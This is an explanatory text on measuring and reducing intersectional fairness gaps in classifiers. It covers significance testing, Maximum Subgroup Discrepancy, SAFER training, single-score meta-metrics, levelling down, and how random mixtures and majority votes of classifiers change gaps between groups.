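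Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on 20 random splits of the Compas and Adult data. For one small group in Compas, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the test never did. In Adult, the test found a significant gap in a large group that the fixed limit missed. But in a very large group, even a one-point gap can be statistically significant, so the developer still has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

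Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. At the 5% level, each fairly treated group has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 32 fairly treated groups and independent tests, the chance of at least one is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. But with 32 groups it raises the required difference from 1.96 to about 3.2 standard errors, so it misses more real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

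The developer can also test the worst-case gap directly, by calculating how large a gap chance would produce if all groups had the same true rate. With 100 people per group and a rate of 50%, 5% of samples would show a gap of more than 18 points among 4 groups, or more than 24 points among 16. The 20-point gaps of classifiers A to D are therefore significant among 4 groups, but would not be among 16.

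### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, propose a measure that needs less data. When applied to a classifier, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) compares each subgroup's share of the selected people with its share of the rejected people, and takes the largest difference:

MSD = max over g of | P(g | Ŷ = 1) − P(g | Ŷ = 0) |

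The subgroups g include every single-attribute group and every combination. Classifier C selects 200 people, 60 of them white men, and rejects 200, 40 of them white men. White men are 30% of the selected and 20% of the rejected, a difference of 10 percentage points. No subgroup has a larger difference, so the MSD is 10 points.

Other distances between two populations can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. One of them, total variation, adds up the differences over all full combinations and so accumulates the chance errors of many small groups. For MSD, the required sample grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. With d two-valued attributes, and N as the smaller of the numbers selected and rejected, the following holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

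true MSD ≤ measured MSD + 4 √( (2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) )

Suppose a lender has selected 5,000 people and rejected 5,000, and wants 95% confidence. The margin is 15 points with 5 attributes and 20 points with 10, although the number of subgroups rises from 242 to 59,048. Even the 15-point margin is larger than the whole discrepancy of classifier C. The typical error is smaller than the guaranteed margin. In experiments on ten real datasets, Němeček and colleagues found that MSD needed far fewer samples than total variation for a good estimate.

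MSD achieves this partly by giving small groups little weight. Němeček and colleagues (2026) prove that a subgroup's discrepancy equals the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues divided by P(Ŷ = 1) × P(Ŷ = 0). For classifier C, that is 0.025 / 0.25, or 10 points. If a lender selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the discrepancy is only 2 points. MSD is therefore suitable for finding a sizeable subgroup that nobody thought to list, but not for protecting a very small one. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) can search for the subgroup with the largest discrepancy or check a named subgroup against a tolerance.

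### Penalising only significant gaps in training

A classifier trained to be fair can also lose accuracy by closing chance gaps that exist only in the training data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting. The "resolution limit" is the point at which the uncertainty about a gap exceeds the gap itself.

The paper measures unfairness by the significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's 95% confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For example, if a group's true-positive rate is 20 points below everyone else's, with an interval from 8 to 32 points, the excess is 8 points.

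Its training method, SAFER, is a form of regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form, SAFER minimises:

prediction loss + λ · average over groups of max(0, |gap| − 1.96 · SE)

Gaps within the range of chance therefore add almost nothing to the penalty. The full version replaces the maximum and the yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations, which the training algorithm needs. It treats the threshold as fixed within each training step, so training cannot lower the penalty by inflating the standard error. It also adds a small penalty without a threshold, because the main penalty fades as a gap approaches the threshold.

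The experiments compared SAFER with six other methods, including a plain penalty on all squared gaps. For each method, the paper reports the most accurate setting whose average excess in true-positive rates was at most half that of an unconstrained model. It measures accuracy by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and is better when lower. The groups overlap because some are defined by one attribute and others by a combination.

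| Dataset | Training cases | Groups | Excess, unconstrained (points) | Excess, SAFER (points) | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4,522 | 228 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 2,483 | 35 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
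| ACS (health coverage) | 25,000 | 71 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER had the lowest log loss on every dataset, but its lead over the plain penalty was substantial only on Adult, which has many groups and few training cases. On German Credit the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison also favours SAFER somewhat, because significant excess is the quantity SAFER is designed to reduce. Each method's setting was also chosen by its test results, and choosing among many models this way makes the selected ones look better than they are.

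There was little to correct in German Credit, where the unconstrained model had on average only 0.3 significant gaps among 31 groups. SAFER kept the log loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. When the researchers removed the significance threshold, the log loss rose to 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a probability of 50%.

The most direct evidence of fairness overfitting comes from simulated data with a true gap of 15 points in some groups. In the smallest of these groups, which each had about six qualified people in the training data, the plain penalty reduced the average measured gap by 9.0 points in training but by only 3.7 points on new data. At a similar log loss, SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points in training and 7.1 points on new data.

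SAFER largely ignores a real gap if the group is too small for the gap to be significant, a serious limitation that the paper acknowledges. In the simulations, the 15-point gap was significant in about 9% of runs with 5 qualified people, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. A less strict significance level would protect smaller groups better but would lose some accuracy.

### When a group is too small to measure

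Developers often drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". In the diabetes sample, dropping every group with fewer than 10 people would remove 8 of the 32 groups. The worst-case gap among the remaining groups would be more reliable, but it would exclude the groups with the least data. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised groups.

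Merging small groups keeps their members in the data but can hide gaps between the groups, just as merging attributes with OR or AND does. Merging is safer when there is reason to expect that the groups are treated similarly, as with neighbouring age bands, than when they have only their small size in common. Either way, the developer should publish the original counts next to the merged result.

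For a group marked "not enough data", *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting the raw gap, its confidence interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. A pooled estimate can also be useful if it appears beside the raw gap.

By the same standard error formula, the developer needs about 246 qualified people to measure a true-positive rate of 80% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. If a quarter of the group is qualified, that means collecting data on nearly 1,000 of its members.

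Some groups will never supply enough cases to measure a gap reliably. For these groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking instead at which features the classifier uses, how the protected attribute could affect them, and what is on record about the organisation's past practice. Suppose only 12 recent refugees have applied to a lender that requires five years of domestic credit history. A selection rate based on 12 people is very weak evidence, but the lender can tell from the rule that none of them could have qualified.

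## Turning many gaps into one score

A lender comparing 24 groups has 24 selection rates and 276 pairwise gaps. To rank several classifiers by fairness, or to train one with a penalty for unfairness, the lender needs a rule that reduces these numbers to one. Lum and colleagues call such a rule a meta-metric. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Base Metric* that most work on intersectional groups uses the worst-case gap by default, often without considering alternatives. All rules that compare groups give a perfect score when every group has the same rate, but when some gaps remain, different rules can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

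### Scores in percentage points

Two simple rules start from the gap on each protected attribute, Δₐ, which is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the groups that attribute a defines:

sum = Σₐ Δₐ

maximum = maxₐ Δₐ

Muffin, a method that joins existing models, adds up terms for the attributes in the quantity it maximises. Multi-Max Mistreatment, the measure Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi use in *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance*, takes the maximum instead. The sum is the same whether one attribute has a gap of 20 points or two attributes have gaps of 10 each. The maximum depends only on the largest gap, so shrinking a smaller one does not improve it.

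Both rules miss gaps that appear only between combinations of attributes, such as classifier C's. Duong and Conrad acknowledge this in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, but they consider it more suitable to treat attributes separately when there are many intersectional groups, because chance inflates the measured gaps between small groups.

Other rules compare the intersectional groups directly. If r_g is the rate of group g, P(g) is its share of the population, r is the overall rate and K is the number of groups, then:

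worst-case gap = max r_g − min r_g

average distance = (1/K) Σ | r_g − r |

size-weighted gap = max over g of P(g) × | r_g − r |

*Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares correction methods using both the worst-case gap and the average distance. The worst-case gap depends only on the best-treated and worst-treated groups. The average distance includes every group, but it can be small even when one group among many fares very badly. The size-weighted gap comes from Kearns and colleagues.

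The table shows the scores these rules give for the selection rates of classifier A, the half-and-half mixture of A and B, and classifier C. All scores are in percentage points, and lower is better. The size-weighted gap covers the four single-attribute groups and the four intersectional ones.

| Classifier | Sum | Maximum | Worst-case gap | Average distance | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
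| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Half A, half B | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

Classifiers A and B have the same scores, so whether mixing them helped depends only on the rule. Mixing halves the maximum, the average distance and the size-weighted gap. The sum stays at 20 because the mixture has half of A's gap by sex and half of B's gap by race. The worst-case gap also stays at 20. C is perfect by the sum and the maximum, but no better than A by the worst-case gap or the average distance.

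Mixing can even worsen the score under another rule, the threshold indicator, which is the share of group pairs whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. Under A, four of the six pairs differ, all by 20 points. Under the mixture, five pairs differ, four by 10 points and one by 20. Mixing therefore raises the share from 67% to 83% if the tolerance is 5 points, but lowers it from 67% to 17% if the tolerance is 15 points.

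Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals on real data. They trained seven standard models on the Adult income data and compared true-positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one rule. One support vector machine was the fairest by the worst-case gap and the least fair by every threshold indicator. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, because the rankings use single estimates of rates in groups that are sometimes small. But the rules also disagreed on 1,000 randomly generated sets of group rates, which have no sampling error. The rank correlations between rules were 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and only 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

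### Ratios, inequality and information

Differential fairness, from Foulds and colleagues, uses the ratio between the highest and lowest rates instead of the difference:

ε = max over g, h of log( r_g / r_h )

The largest ratio for A, the mixture and C is 60/40, or 1.5, so ε is 0.41 for all three. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the measure to other rates, such as the false-positive rate. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to language models, together with one adapted from Kearns and colleagues.

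Unlike a difference, a ratio can make the gap between two groups look small or large depending on whether it compares approvals or rejections. Suppose a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another. The ratio of approvals is about 1.01, which looks harmless, but the ratio of rejections is 2. A developer who uses ratios therefore needs to calculate both and report the larger.

The ratio also depends on only two groups. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, object that two classifiers can have the same ratio and treat the groups in between very differently. They add the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It compares every pair of groups:

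G = ( 1 / 2r ) × Σ Σ P(g) P(h) | r_g − r_h |

G is zero when all groups have the same rate. It is 0.10 for both A and C but 0.075 for the mixture, so mixing helped by this rule. The formula here weights groups by size, which fits the figures Dentcheva and Tian report for two groups.

Their training method minimises a measure of risk that rises when one group's errors exceed the average. They trained it on samples of 20,000 Californians to predict who has public health insurance, and tested it on samples from eight states, including California. The table shows the Gini coefficients of the groups' true-positive rates, averaged over the states and 100 runs, for a plain classifier, the method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, and the new method.

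| Groups compared | Plain classifier | Reductions approach | Dentcheva and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 groups) | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0084 |
| Race (5 groups) | 0.0258 | 0.0276 | 0.0174 |
| Sex and race combined (10 groups) | 0.0420 | 0.0481 | 0.0298 |

The method's advantage grows with the number of groups in absolute terms, from 0.0044 to 0.0122, as Dentcheva and Tian conclude, but it shrinks from 34% to 29% as a share of the plain classifier's coefficient. Much of the inequality among the ten groups may also be due to chance. A statistical test rejected equal true-positive rates in 8.0% of cases for the plain classifier and 6.4% for the new method, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence from the Adult data is stronger. There, the method cut the coefficient by race from 0.0139 to 0.0066, and the test rejected equality in 10% of runs instead of 54%.

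Scores that compare group rates can improve while treatment within the groups becomes more uneven. To check for this, Dentcheva and Tian gave each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongful rejection, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful selection, and measured how unequal these benefits were within groups. Their method reduced this inequality by 2.6–5.6% on Adult and by about 10% on the insurance data, while the methods that constrain group rates increased it slightly.

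Mutual information measures how much a person's group reveals about the decision:

I = Σ Σ P(g, y) × log[ P(g, y) / ( P(g) P(y) ) ]

The sum covers every group g and both decisions y, and is zero if the decision is independent of the group. With logarithms to base 2, A and C each score 0.029 bits and the mixture scores 0.015. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity as a penalty during training. On the Adult dataset, with eight groups defined by sex, race and relationship status, a strong enough penalty brought every pairwise gap in selection rates below 20 percentage points. The results for true-positive rates were slightly weaker, because only about a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes and some groups contain few of them.

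The MIFair experiments also show that which method looks better can depend on the score. They used 20 groups and compared MIFair with a rival method that minimises the sum of the groups' distances from the overall selection rate. At the strongest setting shown, each method did better on the score it was designed to minimise. MIFair had the lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), and the rival had the lower sum of distances (0.081 against 0.191). But the rival's accuracy was only 60%, compared with 79% for MIFair. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, so the rival achieved its small gaps with predictions less accurate than a constant guess.

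Mutual information is also hard to interpret. A lender can explain a 10-point gap to an applicant, but not a score of 0.015 bits. The MIFair paper warns that raw values for different measures, such as selection rates and true-positive rates, are not strictly comparable, and suggests dividing them by the uncertainty of the outcome. It still compares raw values to conclude that one of its models is less biased in accuracy than in selection rates, though it notes that the ordinary gaps show the same pattern.

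### Levelling down

A classifier can close a gap by serving the best-off group worse without serving anyone else better, which is known as levelling down. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two models. The first has a true-positive rate of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off group, and the second has rates of 65% and 95%. Both groups are better off under the second model, but the first has the smaller worst-case gap (10 points against 30) and the smaller ratio of best-off to worst-off rates (1.20 against 1.46).

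Differences and ratios are open to different kinds of levelling down. If a lender halves every group's selection rate, every gap in percentage points halves, while the ratio and the Gini coefficient stay the same. But cutting only the best-off group's rate improves the ratio as well. Ratios of false-positive rates can be even more misleading. If the rates for two groups rise from 10% and 20% to 50% and 60%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2, although the classifier now produces more false positives in both groups. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by converting every measure so that higher is better.

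Overall accuracy is a poor safeguard against harm to the best-off and worst-off groups. When there are many intersectional groups, most people belong to neither, so harm to those two barely changes overall accuracy. Maheshwari and colleagues tested several popular training methods and found no consistent improvement over a model trained without any fairness correction. The methods often improved the older fairness scores by harming the best-off group, or both the best-off and the worst-off. This levelling down is not inevitable, however, since the corrections in *Software Fairness Dilemma* generally raised the rates of the least advantaged groups too.

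One way to rule out any reward for levelling down is to score the worst-off group alone:

worst-off error = max over g of (1 − m_g)

Here m_g measures how well the classifier serves group g, such as its true-positive rate. The second model then scores better, with an error of 35% against 50%. But this rule ignores every group except the worst-off one. A model with true-positive rates of 65% and 95% scores the same as one with 65% for everybody. Progress can also stall if the worst-off group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available data, and the score can reflect an unlucky sample from a small group.

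*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a minimum standard instead of equality. A classifier passes if the available data suggest that every group probably gets at least a certain level of performance. With a minimum true-positive rate of 60%, the second model would pass and the first would fail. The proposal does not specify how high the minimum should be, and it allows large gaps between groups that are above the minimum.

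Maheshwari and colleagues combine the two ideas. If w is the performance for the worst-off group and b for the best-off, their score is:

α (1 − w) + (1 − α) [ 1 − (1 − b) / (1 − w) ]

This form reproduces the paper's worked example. The first part is the worst-off group's error, and the second measures how much lower the best-off group's error is. The weight α sets the balance between them, and a lower score is better. The paper recommends 0.75 where errors harm some groups more than others, or where the data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable. But in the two-model example, the second model scores better only if α is above about 0.81. At 0.75 it scores 0.48 and the first scores 0.43, so the first model comes out ahead even at the setting that emphasises the worst-off group, although it serves both groups worse.

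A developer can also change what the training penalty covers. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, study models that predict numbers instead of classes. They warn that a model trained to minimise the worst-case gap may learn to make larger errors for the best-off group. Their alternative minimises the errors of every other group, which brings those errors closer to the best-off group's level.

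Levelling down is easiest to recognise in error rates, because a higher error rate benefits nobody. It is less clear in selection rates, because a lower rate for the best-off group can allow a higher rate for another group. If a lender has money for exactly 200 loans, as with classifiers A to D, rejecting more men means approving more women.

### Small groups, split groups and attributes with many values

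Suppose again that a lender selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, and that all other groups have equal selection rates. The worst-case gap is about 50 points, compared with 20 for classifier A, and the ratio is infinite. But the size-weighted gap is 0.5 points against A's 5, the Gini coefficient is 0.01 against 0.10, and mutual information is 0.010 bits against 0.029. By these three rules, completely excluding a small minority is fairer than A's 20-point gap between men and women. The average distance gives every group the same weight, but with 24 groups it would still be under 3 points.

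A developer can instead weight groups by the inverse of their size to draw attention to minorities, as Monnier and colleagues note in *Beyond Base Metric*. A developer can also give more weight to gaps between groups that differ on several attributes, such as young white men and older non-white women.

A score should not change when a group is split into two parts with identical rates. The worst-case gap, the ratio, mutual information and the size-weighted Gini coefficient all meet this standard, but the average distance does not. In the mixture of A and B, splitting white men into younger and older men, both with a rate of 60%, raises the average distance from 5 to 6 points. Splitting a group in half also halves its size-weighted gap, unless the undivided group stays on the list.

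When a group is split into two parts with different rates, the worst-case gap can only stay the same or increase, because the original group's rate lies between theirs. Each split also tends to widen the measured gap by chance, so a developer should not compare two classifiers' scores if they were calculated over different lists of groups.

Attributes with many values cause a similar problem. Sex with two values gives one pair of groups, while race with six categories gives 15, so race can dominate a score that adds up the gaps between all pairs. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) considers an average over all the pairs within attributes, as a baseline for its own intersectional measures. Averaging keeps the score from growing with the number of pairs, but sex still contributes only one pair in 16. A 20-point gap by sex with no gap by race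 would score 1.25 points. Averaging within each attribute first, and then across the two, would give 10 points.

Using only the largest gap within each attribute avoids counting pairs. Duong and Conrad report that the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė came to favour this approach after discussions with legal experts. But adding these gaps across attributes can still count one disadvantage twice if two attributes, such as race and nationality, largely identify the same people.

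### Keeping the gaps separate

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the gaps separate. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) handles several attributes with a list of fairness scores, one for each attribute, and sets a requirement for each score. A list shows which group is at a disadvantage, so the developer knows where to look for the cause. It also shows trade-offs that a sum hides. A and the mixture both have a sum of 20, but A has a gap of 20 points by sex and none by race, while the mixture has a gap of 10 points on each. People may reasonably disagree about whether the mixture is an improvement.

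Monnier and colleagues reply that long lists are hard to interpret and that organisations often need a single number, especially in automated work. For instance, a training algorithm with a fairness penalty needs one quantity to minimise. Setting separate limits does not entirely avoid choosing a rule either, because requiring every gap to stay below 10 points is the same as requiring the largest gap to stay below 10 points.

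The two approaches are compatible, because a developer can use one score in training and still publish every group's rate and size, which lets anyone else calculate a different score. For 24 groups, this takes 24 rows rather than one for each of the 276 pairs. The developer can also use the Pareto front to discard any finished model that is no better than another on any gap and worse on at least one, without deciding how to weigh the gaps against each other.

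### Joining fairness and usefulness

Fairness scores don't measure how useful a classifier is, so one that selects everyone scores as perfectly equal even though its decisions carry no information. In *Redefining Fairness*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that separate figures for performance and for fairness on each attribute make methods hard to compare. They propose Multi-Fairness Bonded Utility (MFBU), which combines performance and fairness into a single indicator for any number of protected attributes. The developer chooses the performance and fairness measures. Wang and colleagues define bias as the largest gap in selection rates between intersectional groups.

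Fairness Bonded Utility, an earlier measure for a single attribute, shows the reasoning behind such a comparison. According to *FairAIED* (2024), it first builds a baseline by replacing more and more of the original model's predictions. If the replacement is always the same decision, the gap shrinks towards zero and the predictions become useless. For example, replacing half of classifier A's decisions with rejections would cut its rates to 30% and 20% and its gap to 10 points. A fairness method that also reaches 10 points improves on this crude substitution only if it keeps more accuracy. Fairness Bonded Utility then grades methods by level. Methods that beat the baseline on both performance and fairness are "jointly advantageous", and those that fall short of it receive lower levels.

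Wang and colleagues also combine the two aims when they build decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions. They score each possible question by:

(1 − α) × information gain − α × imparity

Information gain is how much the answer to a question reduces uncertainty about the true outcome. Imparity is the largest difference in that reduction between any two intersectional groups, and α sets how much fairness counts. Imparity differs from a gap in selection rates because a question can be equally informative about two groups and still lead the tree to select far more people from one of them, if more of that group's members had good outcomes in the past.

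A joint metric makes comparison easier, but it requires another value judgement, namely how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. It can also hide levelling down if it measures performance by overall accuracy, which changes little when a small group is harmed. MFBU appeared in the same paper as a method that Wang and colleagues wanted to evaluate, so tests by other researchers would be more convincing evidence that MFBU ranks methods sensibly.

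### Why data cannot choose the rule

Data can settle some disagreements about scores, such as how much a score varies by chance, whether it misses a group that matters, and whether two rules rank the available classifiers differently. But data cannot settle whether one gap of 20 points is worse than two gaps of 10, or whether a small group should count as much as a large one, so people who agree on every group's rate can still disagree on these questions.

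The purpose of the classifier is often a better guide. Monnier and George, in *Intersectional Fairness Score*, suggest that the main goal in healthcare may be to improve results for the worst-off group, while in other areas the law may require more equality among all groups. *Beyond Base Metric* gives two more examples. In criminal justice, where a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom, a developer might count only large gaps in false-positive rates. For income, where the concern may be widespread inequality, the developer might add up the gaps in selection rates between all pairs of groups. The paper presents these as illustrations, since fully justifying them would require experts on the subject and on the people affected.

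Researchers also disagree about what an intersectional score should detect. Kanubala and Valera point out in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* that legal and social theory emphasise disadvantages that are more than the sum of separate ones, and they question whether the usual measures can identify them. The worst-case gap can't, because it is 20 points both for classifier A, which disadvantages women of both races equally, and for classifier C, which disadvantages only white women and non-white men. A developer who wants to tell the two apart can subtract the gap by sex among non-white people from the gap by sex among white people. The result is 20 − 20 = 0 points for A and 20 − (−20) = 40 points for C.

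A developer can first check whether the choice of rule matters by scoring every candidate classifier with each rule that someone could reasonably defend. If the same classifier scores best under every rule, the choice has no practical effect. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which people's disadvantage should count most, and give reasons that those people can examine.

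## When combining classifiers narrows a gap and when it widens one

Whichever score a developer chooses, an ensemble can improve it only by changing the groups' rates. A random mixture of classifiers can cancel out their gaps. But a majority vote can have a larger gap than any of its members, and it can have a gap even when none of them does.

### Mixing classifiers at random

A random mixture of classifiers averages their selection rates in every group, so it also averages the gaps between groups, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For example, classifier C selects 60% of white men and non-white women and 40% of white women and non-white men, and classifier D does the reverse. Each has a worst-case gap of 20 points. If a lender mixes them equally, every group has an expected rate of 50%, which leaves no gap by sex, by race or between intersectional groups.

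A, B and D cannot achieve this. If the lender uses them with probabilities a, b and d, the expected rates in percent are:

- White men: 60 − 20d
- White women: 60 − 20a
- Non-white men: 60 − 20b
- Non-white women: 40

The probabilities add up to 1, so the first three rates average 53.3%, and the highest of them cannot be below that. The worst-case gap is therefore at least 13.3 points. The lender reaches this minimum by using each classifier a third of the time. As with A and B alone, changing the probabilities cannot raise the rate for non-white women.

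Closing every gap requires at least one classifier in the pool that treats non-white women better than the average of the other groups, as C does. The same is true of any other group that most of the pool disadvantages. A developer who discards every classifier that favours such a group may remove the one that the mixture needs. Such classifiers are not always enough, because their gaps must cancel for all groups at once. If a mixture can close every gap among K groups, then a mixture of at most K classifiers can too, and algorithms can compute the probability of using each one.

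A random mixture's worst-case gap is never larger than the weighted average of its members' worst-case gaps. But the lender has to draw a classifier separately for each applicant. If it drew C or D once and used that classifier all year, the year's decisions would have a 20-point gap either way. Even with separate draws, the actual rates vary around the expected ones. In a group of 100, they typically deviate by 2 to 5 points when C and D are mixed, depending on how many people the two classifiers disagree about.

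*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* gives an example of choosing between two classifiers with unequal probabilities. The first selects two-thirds of one sex and nobody of the other, while the second selects a third of the other sex and nobody of the first. Using the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time gives both sexes a selection rate of 22%.

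Mixing classifiers can also equalize selection rates with less loss of accuracy. In another of the paper's examples, high values of a feature indicate qualified men but unqualified women. A single threshold on this feature gives men and women equal selection rates only if it selects everyone or nobody, and either choice is right half the time. Two other thresholds each select half of one sex and nobody of the other. An equal mixture of these two selects 25% of each sex and is right 75% of the time.

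The averaging rule also applies to true-positive and false-positive rates, because the number of qualified people in a group does not depend on the classifier. It fails for precision, the share of selected people who are qualified. Suppose one classifier has a precision of 80% for both sexes and selects 50 men and 10 women, while another has a precision of 60% for both and selects 10 men and 50 women. An equal mixture of the two has a precision of 77% for men and 63% for women, although neither classifier has a gap on its own.

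Equal rates can also hide differences within groups. In another example from the paper, two classifiers each select half of the men and half of the women, but they select the same men and different women. Under an equal mixture, half of the men are always selected and the other half never are, while every woman has a 50% chance. The paper suggests that this may be fairer to the women than either classifier alone, and notes that existing measures of fairness between groups do not capture the difference.

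### Fair parts in an unfair system

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens when several fair classifiers operate together. It deals mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision have similar chances. It also extends the results to group measures.

Dwork and Ilvento give the example of an advertising platform with a single slot. Suppose an employer bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. A grocery service, which always outbids the employer, bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because their shopping habits differ. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each advertiser may be fair for its own task, but the platform gives equally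 qualified people unequal chances of seeing the job. Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for any two tasks that each distinguish between some people, there are fair classifiers that together produce this kind of unfairness under any rule for settling ties.

Their remedy resembles a random mixture. The platform picks one advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and applies only that advertiser's classifier. If it picks each advertiser half the time, each person has a 0.25 probability of seeing the job advertisement.

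Another example is college admissions, where an applicant may care most about getting at least one offer. Suppose two colleges each admit 50% of men and 50% of women. If they admit the same men but different women, 50% of men and 100% of women get an offer, a gap of 50 points even though neither college has a gap on its own.

Dwork and Ilvento also found that combining systems makes intersectional problems worse. An employer may achieve equal rates by race and by gender without noticing that it treats parents of a particular race and gender unfairly. It may not be allowed to ask who is a parent, while other systems that feed into its hiring, such as advertising, can legitimately treat parents differently. Testing the parts separately is therefore not enough to establish whether the whole system is fair.

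### What a majority vote does to a gap

A majority vote also depends on which people the members agree about. The simplest case is three members that each select a person from a given group with probability p, independently of each other. The vote selects that person with probability:

v = 3p² − 2p³

The table applies this formula to pairs of groups.

| Members' selection rates | Members' gap (points) | Vote's selection rates | Vote's gap (points) |
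|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 64.8% and 35.2% | 29.6 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 | 89.6% and 64.8% | 24.8 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 | 97.2% and 89.6% | 7.6 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 | 10.4% and 2.8% | 7.6 |

Voting moves every rate away from 50%. It widens the gap if both rates are between about 21% and 79%, and narrows it if both are above or both below that range. A narrower gap can be misleading when rates are low, because the ratio between the groups' rates can still grow. In the last row, the gap shrinks from 10 to 7.6 points, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3.7. Adding members moves the rates further from 50%. With 21 independent members, rates of 60% and 40% become about 83% and 17%, which widens the gap from 20 to about 65 points.

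Real classifiers are rarely independent, since they usually learn from the same data. If they always agree, the vote makes the same decisions as each member, so the gap doesn't change. Other patterns of agreement can have almost any effect. Suppose three members each select 60 people from a group of 100, which makes 180 votes. If 90 people receive two votes each, the vote selects 90 people. If 40 people receive three votes and the other 60 receive one, it selects only 40. Three members that each select 60% of men and 60% of women could therefore produce a vote with a 50-point gap, if the first pattern holds for one sex and the second for the other.

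### Guarantees about true-positive rates

Guarantees for voting therefore need an assumption about how the members' errors overlap. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses a condition called competence and applies it to medical images, where the true-positive rate is the share of sick people the classifier detects.

For each sick person, let W be the share of members that miss the disease. The ensemble is competent for a group if, for every t from 0 up to ½:

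P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

Suppose that in every group, among the sick people for whom the classifiers' vote falls within a given distance of a tie, the vote is right at least as often as it is wrong, whatever the distance. Then voting cannot lower any group's true-positive rate below the average of the individual classifiers' rates for that group. So if every classifier detects at least 70% of the sick people in each group, the vote does too.

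Combining classifiers preserves equality between groups less reliably. Suppose three members each detect 80% of the sick people in two groups. If they miss the same people in one group and make independent errors in the other, a majority vote detects 80% in the first group and 89.6% in the second. Neither group's detection rate falls, but a gap of 9.6 points appears. Rystrøm and colleagues prove an upper limit on such gaps. In its simplest form, the limit is the members' largest gap plus the highest rate at which two members disagree about the sick people in any one group. In this example the limit is 32 points, well above the actual gap. Rystrøm and colleagues consider these gaps less worrying than others because they arise when one group does better than required.

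The condition also needs checking. Rystrøm and colleagues prove that an ensemble is competent for a group if every member's true-positive rate there is above 50% and the members' errors are independent. They point out that a high enough rate guarantees competence even without independence. But that rate could be much higher than 50%. In the earlier example, three members each selected 60% of a group of 100 people, and their vote selected 40%. If all 100 people are sick, these percentages are true-positive rates, so the vote falls below 50% even though every member is above it. Some overlap in errors is normal, because patients with unusual symptoms are likely to be difficult for every member.

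Chance is another problem, because a member that meets the minimum on one sample may miss it on the next. To be confident of a true-positive rate of k on new data, the developer needs to require a higher rate on the data used for tuning:

required rate = k + z √( k(1 − k) (1/m + 1/n) )

Here m and n are the numbers of sick people from the group in the tuning and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 60 sick people in each, a developer who wants at least 50% on the test data has to require about 65% on the tuning data.

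Rystrøm and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, two of skin conditions and one of glaucoma, with as few as 60 sick people in the smallest group. Their ensemble has 21 members that share one pretrained network for processing images. They train each member on a different part of the data and use the rest to correct it for fairness, so the ensemble as a whole wastes little data. They score each method by the best accuracy it can achieve while meeting a minimum true-positive rate, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%.

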